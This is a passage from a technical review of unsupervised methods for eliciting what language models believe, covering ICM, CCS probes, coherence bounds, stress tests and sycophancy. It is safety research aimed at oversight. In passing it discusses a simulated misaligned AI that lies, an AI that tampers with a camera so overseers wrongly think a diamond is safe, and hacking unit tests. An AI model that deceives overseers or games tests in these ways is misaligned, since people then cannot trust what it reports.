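Marking every claim "True" would also score well, because the pattern is easy to continue. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

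Here $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\alpha$ is usually 50. The rules for contradiction are simple: two different answers to a math problem can't both be true, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
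3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. The table shows scores for three of these and for one labelling that breaks the rules. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same probability.

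| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | $\alpha\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.92 | −16.7 | 4 | −20.7 |

The first labelling matches the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second reverses every label, which also expresses a single concept, but a model that has learned the word assigns those labels a lower probability. ICM therefore gets some information about which label means "true" from the wording of the task, whereas CCS gets none. The third labelling favours both honesty and cheating on tests, so each label is hard to predict from the others.

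With these numbers the contradictory labelling scores higher, because the penalty is small. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so one pair lowers $U$ by 2. At $\alpha = 50$, a 4% fall in the probability of a single label lowers $U$ by as much. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, and why their algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

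### The search

A set of 2,560 claims has $2^{2560}$ possible labellings, far too many to check. ICM instead searches them with a version of simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as the search goes on.

1. It gives eight claims random labels.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds more likely, given the other labels so far. The claim may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
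3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest $U$.
4. It keeps the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\log n}\right)$$

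A change that lowers $U$ by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth.

If the search starts with no random labels, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing. Starting with random labels for every claim often leaves the search stuck in a bad solution. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

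ICM can't handle long texts because all the labelled claims have to fit into one prompt. For long texts, Wen and colleagues use a variant without annealing. The model first labels everything without examples. The variant then splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. It settles each contradiction in favour of the most confident label.

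### Results against human and true labels

The table compares the accuracy of CCS probes and Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different labels. The models judged solutions to GSM8K math problems, answers to TruthfulQA questions, pairs of chatbot replies from the Alpaca dataset, and pairs of blog posts. For the blog posts, the task was to pick the one written by a man. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other three tasks.

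| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The reference labels are the true ones except on Alpaca, where each comes from a single crowd worker. CCS is at a disadvantage here because it trains only a probe.

The gender task is closest to the situation elicitation is meant for, because the model is better at it than people are. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test posts, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. ICM reached about 80%, the same as with true labels. A model that only predicted human guesses would have done much worse.

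ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better and counted whichever poem mentioned the sun as correct. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so searching for coherent labels could not reveal this preference. Greater capability wouldn't help either, because the missing information is about what the developer wants, which a few human labels would supply.

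Wen and colleagues also used the long-text variant to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude Sonnet 4's pretrained model. They trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on these labels, then trained a chat assistant against it. They trained a second assistant against a reward model that used production-grade human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude Opus 4 scored both assistants, so the scores measure how well their replies fit that model's criteria rather than whether they are true.

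The pattern of errors in the labels matters as well as the number of errors. When Wen and colleagues gave models example labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, the models did substantially worse than with ICM's labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same on tasks about the opinions and preferences of different groups, where ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. However, errors that fit the other labels are the hardest to notice, because the score doesn't reveal them.

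### Simpler techniques that do almost as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examined which parts of ICM produce its results. The simplest technique tested was to prompt the model with randomly labeled examples, which still make the task and the answer format clearer. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within a point of that achieved by prompting with true labels.

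A better technique combined two parts of ICM, bootstrapping and enforced consistency. In bootstrapping, the model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of those labeled claims then serve as examples in the prompt for the next batch, and labels from that batch go into a longer prompt. Enforced consistency marks the highest-scoring of several competing answers to a question as true and the answers that contradict it as false. The table shows what share of the gap between the untrained model and true labels each technique closed.

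| Technique | Used in a prompt | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

So on these datasets the annealing search adds little. Mutual predictability may still be useful, since bootstrapping also chooses each label based on others and can raise mutual predictability without explicitly optimizing for it. But the result does show that matching a few thousand true labels is easy on these benchmarks. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy for the model with no examples and 78% with true labels, which leaves only three points to elicit. Wen and colleagues had measured about 65% with no examples. Their prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to predict a number next, and this may explain part of the difference.

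With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 points. The unsupervised techniques mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new, and that the model's own labels can't do this. They didn't test ICM itself at this size.

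They also couldn't reproduce ICM's results on two datasets, even with the original code and with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and declined to 60%. Without true labels, nobody could have known when to stop the search. Other researchers, including Mahbub and colleagues, have had more success on other data, so the method can work, but it seems to be fragile.

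It is also slow, because each step has to predict every existing label again, so the total work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims takes at least 32,000 predictions, which took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

### What coherence can guarantee

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of labels by adding the labels one at a time:

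$$\chi(y_1, \dots, y_m) = \sum_{n=1}^{m} \log_2 P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM's score is slightly different because each label depends on all the others, so labels can support each other in a circle. Suppose a model is certain that two claims are either both true or both false, and gives a 10% chance that they are true. Each label follows from the other with certainty, so "both true" and "both false" both have a mutual predictability of zero, which is the best possible score. But their coherence is −3.3 for "both true" and −0.15 for "both false". A false but mutually supporting set of beliefs could therefore do better under ICM's score than under coherence.

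Leaving out the minus sign, coherence is also the number of bits needed to describe the labels using the model's predictions. Labels that follow a pattern the model already knows take few bits. Qiu and colleagues use this to bound how far accuracy on all the questions can differ from accuracy on $N$ questions with known answers. With probability $1 - \delta$,

$$\big|\text{accuracy on all} - \text{accuracy on } N\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

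With 1,000 known answers and $\delta = 5\%$, labels that take 50 bits to describe have an overall accuracy within 23 percentage points of their accuracy on the known answers. For labels that take 500 bits, the margin is 71 points, which makes the bound nearly useless.

The guarantee depends on the known answers as well as on coherence, and without any known answers the bound guarantees nothing. The $N$ questions must also be a random sample of all the questions, but supervisors of a superhuman model could check only the easier ones. ICM uses no known answers beyond what the model learned in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can do as well as combining it with known answers, because the model has already learned many answers in pretraining, but they have only a heuristic argument.

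Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that prefer labels with short descriptions, the best worst-case bound on accuracy comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to the source of the correct answers. They recommend a pretrained model as the best one available. This is a reason to expect coherence to work better in stronger models, though they stress that a method with the best bound can still lose to others in practice. A pretrained model also approximates human writing, so where most people repeat the same mistake, the mistake may take fewer bits to describe than the truth.

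Qiu and colleagues respond that most false systems of belief conflict with something in the training data, and that models with stronger reasoning will find more of these conflicts. That seems right for a conspiracy theory, which has to explain away many facts. The argument helps less with an isolated error, such as a wrong date that every reference work copies, because correcting it would make little else more coherent. They leave open whether the evidence is enough to single out the truth.

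Their experiment on scale used Qwen3 models of various sizes to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. Larger pretrained Qwen3 models gave coherence scores that corresponded better to the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. The trend was weaker for Qwen3 models further trained as chatbots. These results are only suggestive, because eight chatbots are a small sample and the ratings measure what people like.

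Pursuing coherence can also eventually make answers less accurate. When Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to math problems in light of its other answers, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, though picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the loss from continuing. According to the theory, accuracy can also suffer when the unlabelled examples greatly outnumber the relevant examples from earlier training, which might help explain the collapses with larger training sets.

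Studies of reinforcement learning in which a model rewards its own answers have found similar failures. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how this training pushes the model towards the answer it initially gave most often to each problem, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Collapse becomes more likely as the number of training problems grows. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training succeeds at first and then collapses, and that using a small dataset prevents the collapse.

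Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a guarantee of improvement that doesn't require known answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a credence of 0.9 in one wording and 0.5 in another. The nearest consistent model, measured by squared distance, gives both wordings 0.7. If an ideal model would give both 0.9, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.08. If it would give both 0.2, the error falls from 0.58 to 0.50. In both cases the error falls by 0.08, which is the squared distance between the original credences and the consistent ones.

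Removing an inconsistency always brings a model closer to any consistent ideal, but by no more than the size of the inconsistency. A model with a credence of 0.1 in both wordings of a true claim doesn't improve at all. If stronger models contradict themselves less, they have less to gain. The guarantee also applies to credences, so a model can move closer to the ideal and still give fewer right answers. If its credences in two wordings of a true claim are 0.6 and 0.3, averaging them gives 0.45, which lowers its squared error but changes it from right in one wording to wrong in both.

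### How much the comparison of 8B with 70B shows

Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM improves as the pretrained model becomes more capable. Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, where ICM fell moderately short of true labels with Llama 8B and matched them with Llama 70B. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures ICM against true labels on the same model.

Still, two models from one family on one dataset can't establish a trend. The larger model reaches only 92% with true labels, and a comparison near that ceiling can't show whether a method would keep up on harder questions.

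The consistency rule used for TruthfulQA also leaks information about the true labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, it requires answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government. The dataset counts London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong answers, so the rule forces all four to have the same label. If a model labels London as wrong because it is a capital, the rule then gives Saint Petersburg the same label, even if the model has no information about that city. A larger model is more likely to label at least one answer to each question confidently, so the leak may have helped it more. Wen and colleagues found that results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse without the rule, so the leak can't explain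 most of ICM's success. But the difference between the 8B and 70B results is also only moderate, so the leak could account for some of it.

Their own reward models show the opposite pattern. With 5,000 pairs of replies, the ICM reward model's accuracy rose from 69% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 79% with the stronger Sonnet 4. Compared with using the same number of human labels, however, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku and behind with Sonnet. In an earlier version of the work, summarised in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), an assistant based on Haiku 3.5 beat its human-supervised counterpart. The later assistant, based on Sonnet 4, only matched its counterpart on average. Wen and colleagues suggest that high-quality human labels can teach a model things it doesn't yet know, and still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. They may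 be right, but in these results ICM did worse relative to human supervision with the stronger model.

Mahbub and colleagues tested more models, with a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. On questions about opinions in different countries, only Llama 70B did as well with ICM's labels as with true labels, and most of the others recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain from true labels. On a task about which style of reply a user prefers, the smaller model in every family benefited more from ICM than the larger one. OLMo 7B did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

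Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found that ICM's labels on moral questions were about 12 points more accurate with Llama 70B than with Llama 8B. But OLMo 2 13B did about as well as Llama 70B. The larger Llama model was also more accurate before ICM. On utilitarian questions, ICM raised accuracy from 52% to 60% with the 8B model and from 76% to 82% with the 70B model, so the larger model gained no more. In all these tasks, the correct answer is whatever a group of people thinks, so a method could do well by predicting human opinion.

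The results fit a minimum level of capability better than steady improvement. A model has to understand the concept before it can label examples consistently with it, and a model that is too weak gains little or gets worse. Above that minimum, ICM's advantage over human labels grows in some comparisons and shrinks in others. These datasets are also all fairly easy for the method. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) found that no technique worked reliably on harder datasets, including bootstrapping, which it used as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute.

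## Telling the model's belief from what people believe

A set of credences can be consistent without describing the truth. What most people believe is fairly coherent, and so is what a political party holds or what a character in the prompt would say. Each of these gives opposite credences to a statement and its negation, and rewording the statement hardly changes them. Representing all of them would help a model predict human writing. A consistency test can therefore at best narrow the search to such truth-like features. Another method is needed to identify the one that expresses the model's own belief and rule out the others, of which ARC's human simulator is the best known.

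### Every yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss on its own hardly narrows the search at all. Take any rule $h$ that assigns each question $q$ a 1 or a 0, whether or not the rule has anything to do with truth. Define a probe whose credence in the "Yes" text is $h(q)$ and whose credence in the "No" text is $1 - h(q)$. Its consistency loss and its confidence loss are then

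$$\left[h(q) + (1 - h(q)) - 1\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ has to be 0. The average that CCS uses to answer the question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))\right] = h(q)$$

So the probe has the best possible loss and answers every question according to the arbitrary rule.

The table shows three such probes. Each cell gives the credence in "Yes" and then the credence in "No".

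| Question | Truth | A common belief | Begins with "Are" or "Is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Can a goldfish remember anything for a week? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

All three have zero loss, although the probe in the last column depends only on the first word. Four questions allow $2^4 = 16$ such columns, all with zero loss.

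A real probe's credences never quite reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using their symmetrical confidence loss. Suppose a probe has credences of 0.9 in "Yes" and 0.2 in "No". Subtracting each credence from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency and confidence losses are both 0.01 before and after, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Anyone can therefore make a trained probe give any pattern of answers, without changing its loss, by doing this on the right questions.

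The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can compute each of these patterns, or that training would find them. A linear probe with more weights than training texts can fit almost any pattern on those texts, but most such patterns would be useless on new questions. In practice, the pattern that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Truth could be one of them, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss favours it over any other prominent feature.

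### Distracting words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the extra words were added. The top principal component and a simple clustering method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, some of them perfectly.

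It may seem odd that CCS can do this, since both texts in a contrast pair end with the same extra word. The probe has to respond to a combination:

| Label in the text | Extra word | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The two texts for each review get opposite credences, so the loss is zero, and the answer depends only on the extra word. Subtracting the group averages doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't with the random words in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. The model must represent the combination of the label and the word along a separate direction, because no weighted sum of the two could produce this pattern.

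A stated opinion is more realistic than a stray word at the end of a prompt, so in another experiment the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves, and the choice of layer made little difference. A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view about five times to produce a clear effect, while one mention was enough for the two models without such training.

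Farquhar and colleagues also tested a case where the model had to infer the opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate, and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is the most worrying failure for CCS because no word in the final example reveals the opinion, but it is also the least consistent.

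These results do not prove that the probes detect a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe in the film-review experiment might only detect whether the label matches the word attributed to her. The prompt also makes it likely that the next speaker will agree with Alice, so the probe may have found the model's prediction of the next word. Either way, the method found something other than the correct answer, and the loss did not indicate this.

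### Burns's case that only a few candidates remain

Collin Burns had considered this problem a year earlier. He agreed that CCS might find what people would say instead of what a superhuman model believes, and expected further unsupervised tests to tell the two apart. His argument rests on four hypotheses about a future model:

1. It will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
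2. Researchers can find them all.
3. One of them will be what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can supply the information needed to choose that one without labels.

The argument for a small number of truth-like features is that a feature has to be useful for predicting text in general. When a model reads a random question and answer, it may help to represent whether the answer is true and whether a person would think so. Representing whether Bill Gates would think so would rarely help, unless the prompt mentions him.

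Burns suggests running a method like CCS repeatedly to find all the candidates. After the first run finds a feature, the next would search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

He argues that the model's own belief will be among them by considering a prompt that lists very hard questions with correct answers. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers to similar questions if it knows them, even when no person could answer. To do so, it would have to infer that the text's author is reliable, and representing whether each statement is true would help with that. If ordinary training didn't produce such a feature, developers could write prompts that make a truthful and superhuman author seem plausible.

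Choosing between $k$ candidates takes $\log_2 k$ bits, so two candidates take one bit and eight take three. Burns expects to need between one and three bits, and thinks the problem would be nearly solved even if it took ten, which is enough to choose between 1,024 candidates. By comparison, specifying the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions from scratch takes 1,000 bits.

When the only candidate features are what people would say and what the model believes, Burns proposes comparing them on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human-opinion feature should give credences near 0.5 because people don't know the answers, while the model's own belief should be near 0 or 1. Researchers would choose the more confident feature, without needing to know any of the answers.

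A harder case is a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say, since such an AI could be just as knowledgeable. Researchers who had found both features but didn't know which was which could still tell when the two disagreed, and those would be the cases in which the misaligned AI lies. In a rough sketch, Burns conjectures that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the activations behind the misaligned feature than from those behind the honest one. One difficulty is that both features belong to the same network, which may represent the disagreement in activations that both depend on.

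### Where the argument could fail

Farquhar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that there will be only a few candidates. Text on the internet comes from many political groups, cultures and famous people, and a model that represents their beliefs will predict it better. Burns could reply that his claim is about features the model represents whatever the prompt, and that the model represented Alice's opinion only because the prompt mentioned her. That seems a fair reply to the experiments, but it helps only if researchers can tell which opinions a prompt has led the model to represent, and a real document may imply an author's views without stating them.

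There could also be many candidates even if the model doesn't represent many people. Suppose it stores facts in separate groups, such as medicine, economics and climate, and each group has its own direction that separates true statements from false ones. A probe can add these directions together, reversing any of them, and still give opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Three groups allow $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and 20 groups allow about a million. One of these combinations matches the truth, and another may match what some political party believes.

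Researchers might be able to supply twenty bits, since in this example one correct label from each group would be enough to tell the model's beliefs from people's. But if people are mistaken about a group of facts, researchers could easily get its label wrong.

Finding the candidates one after another is also difficult, because the two features that matter most, truth and human opinion, are closely related. If people are right about 95% of the questions in a balanced dataset, the correlation between the two is 0.9, so a search for something uncorrelated with human opinion would miss truth. At best it would find what remains of truth after subtracting 0.9 times human opinion. This remainder is ±0.1 on the questions that people get right and ±1.9 on the others. Researchers would like to find this feature, but it is close to zero on 95% of the questions, and the confidence loss penalises such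 features. They would do better to search a dataset on which the model and people often disagree, if they could recognise one.

The model's own belief can be among the candidates only if the model has a belief and represents it when it reads the statement. Even then, the test on very hard questions can go wrong, because people don't always realize when they don't know the answer. The next table gives made-up credences for three kinds of question.

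| Kind of question | What people would say | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| People are undecided, the model knows | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| People are confidently wrong, the model knows | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Nobody knows | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test works on questions where people are undecided and the model knows the answer. It can't distinguish the two features where people are confidently wrong, as many complexity theorists presumably were about 3-SAT, because both features are then far from 0.5. A few such questions would do little harm, though. Even if people were confidently wrong about 40 out of 100 questions and undecided about the rest, the human-opinion feature would be 0.18 away from 0.5 on average, compared with 0.47 for the model's belief.

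In the SmartVault, though, the AI chooses plans whose videos convince people that the diamond is safe, so people would be confidently wrong whenever a plan succeeds by tampering with the camera. Researchers would have to choose the feature using other questions, where the evidence hasn't been selected to convince people, and hope that it still tracks the model's belief about the diamond.

A more basic weakness is that the test only rules out features that become undecided on questions beyond human knowledge. A probe that detects "Banana" stays confident on those questions, as does a probe that tracks a dogmatic character's opinions. The test therefore works for the two candidates Burns describes, but it could easily lead us to choose the wrong feature from a longer list.

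### Stress tests with unlabelled and easy data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on problems of this kind, using pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used prompts and others trained linear probes. The methods could use unlabelled examples of the task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

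Canavan and colleagues ran the tests on salient features with the 8-billion-parameter model. They added features to pairs of solutions to GSM8K math problems and also used two datasets in which a competing feature occurs naturally.

| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct math solution | A professor's stated answer, right or wrong at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
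| Choose the correct math solution | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Choose the correct math solution | One solution in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is correct | Whether it is left-wing | All methods except ensembles of principal components followed politics more than fact |
| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic | All methods except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |

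The results for political statements are more troubling than those for the professor, because nobody planted the competing feature. The question in the prompt was plainly about factual correctness, which was uncorrelated with political leaning in the data. When the question was about political leaning instead, the same methods did well. They seem to have found the most prominent feature in the statements regardless of the question. Without fact-checked labels, a researcher would have had no sign of the error.

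A paraphrase penalty would probably not have helped, because rewording a left-wing statement leaves it left-wing. Canavan and colleagues did try cluster normalisation, which had stopped random words from misleading the probes in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or the principal component when a professor's opinion was present.

The next tests used unbalanced training data. Someone who wants to detect malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. This is a problem for methods that subtract group averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so subtracting each group's average should also remove the difference between true and false. As expected, CCS and the principal component did much worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct. But when every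 solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data. The same reasoning predicts failure there too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

They then tested whether methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use the unbalanced data, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Other methods could reach 0.75 on the smaller model if the training data were balanced.

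This looks like evidence that easy labels generalise further in stronger models, and it is surprising that labels about numbers help to detect malicious code. But it is one comparison of two models, and the larger one may also be better at recognising malicious commands. To show that the method works better in more capable models, we would need to know how close each probe came to one trained on correct labels for the same model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that unsupervised methods already did poorly on balanced command data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

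### Confidence on questions with no answer

Burns's test needs a probe that is confident only when the model knows the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested something close to this by mixing math solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Correct solutions should get high scores and wrong ones low scores, with the opinions in between. If $G$ stands for the scores on the math solutions and $P$ for those on the opinions, the relative confidence on math is

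$$\frac{\frac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac12\mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac12\mathrm{Var}(P) + \frac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. Suppose the math scores have a variance of 4 and the opinion scores a variance of 1, with equal averages. The relative confidence is then 2/2.5, or 80%. If the opinions also had a variance of 4, it would be 50%, meaning that the method was just as confident about them. A method can also do badly by separating the two subjects. With variances of 4 and 1 but averages 4 apart, the figure is 31%.

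Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. Canavan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter model here, so the failure is hard to blame on a weak model. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers correct, which gave a coherent set of labels that described a political viewpoint.

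Burns's test uses confidence as a sign of knowledge, but in this experiment the methods were also confident about opinions, which have no correct answer. The experiment differs somewhat from the test he had in mind, because his questions have answers that people don't know and because the mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial.

### Combining probes and adding labels

If the most prominent feature in a dataset is the wrong one, a less prominent one may be right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components. One version, which used no labels, added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on most examples. This should cancel errors that vary between probes, but it would reinforce an error most of them share.

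Another version weighted each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 counted about seven times as much as one with 0.5. Only ensembles of principal components followed fact more than politics on the political statements, and on the comments even they followed toxicity more closely.

The recent method in these tests most similar to VINC-S is a linear probe trained on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled task and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. Like VINC-S, it combines confidence, negation consistency and labels, but it has no paraphrase term and finds its direction by gradual training instead of computing an eigenvector. The unsupervised loss was meant to find the features that matter in the hard task, and the labels were meant to exclude the irrelevant ones.

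Combining the labels with the unsupervised loss didn't do so reliably. The combined method was among those that followed political leaning and toxicity, and its relative confidence on math was below 60%. On the unbalanced command data with the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored at most 0.75, while the labels alone gave 0.87, so adding the unsupervised loss evidently made the probe worse in that case.

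A likely reason is that statements about numbers have no political content. If one direction tracks truth on number comparisons and another tracks political leaning, a probe that adds the two can fit all the easy labels and still separate political statements by party, so both losses are low. Labels can rule out a competing feature only if they include examples where it disagrees with the truth, which is the aliasing problem again. The same would apply to the label term in VINC-S. Easy examples closer to the hard task, such as political claims that are simple to check, might work better.

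### Whether larger models are swayed less by stated beliefs

Stated opinions hurt the math results more than punctuation or tense did, so it matters whether stronger models give those opinions less weight. Early evidence suggested that they give them more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, a tendency known as sycophancy.

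In recent tests on factual questions, larger models were mostly less likely to go along with false claims. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took questions that each model had answered correctly and put false claims such as "The capital of France is London" before them. Larger models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families followed the claims less often, but instruction-trained Qwen3 models still followed them often at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. Pretrained models generally followed the claims at least as often as instruction-trained ones. The main exception was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which followed them about 18 percentage points more often after instruction training.

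*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often than smaller ones when a user suggested a wrong answer. They were no better at recovering from their own mistakes. All the models were more accurate when the user suggested the right answer and less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong.

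In both studies, the evidence that larger models resist false claims comes only from questions that each model answered correctly without the claim. But elicitation matters most for questions near the limits of what a model knows.

The trend is less clear for questions without a correct answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Newer models often resisted a user who sought agreement with "right?", at least with some wordings of the question. But when the user said they had chosen an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Parikh suggests that the models respond to the form of the request, and notes that the data can't separate the effect of a model's capability from that of its release date.

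Following an opinion isn't always a failure to report a belief. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a reliable source contradicts the user, models side with the source more often. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in the right answer to a math problem, and a professor who is right 90% of the time gives the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the model's credence should fall to

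$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14$$

A probe that read this belief perfectly would give the professor's answer and fail the stress test. A stronger model that began with a credence of 0.99 should end at about 0.92 and keep its answer. Some of the failures with Alice and the professor may therefore reflect what the model believed after reading the prompt, and such failures should be rarer in models that know more. This can't explain why some probes followed random words or political leaning, since neither is evidence about the answer.

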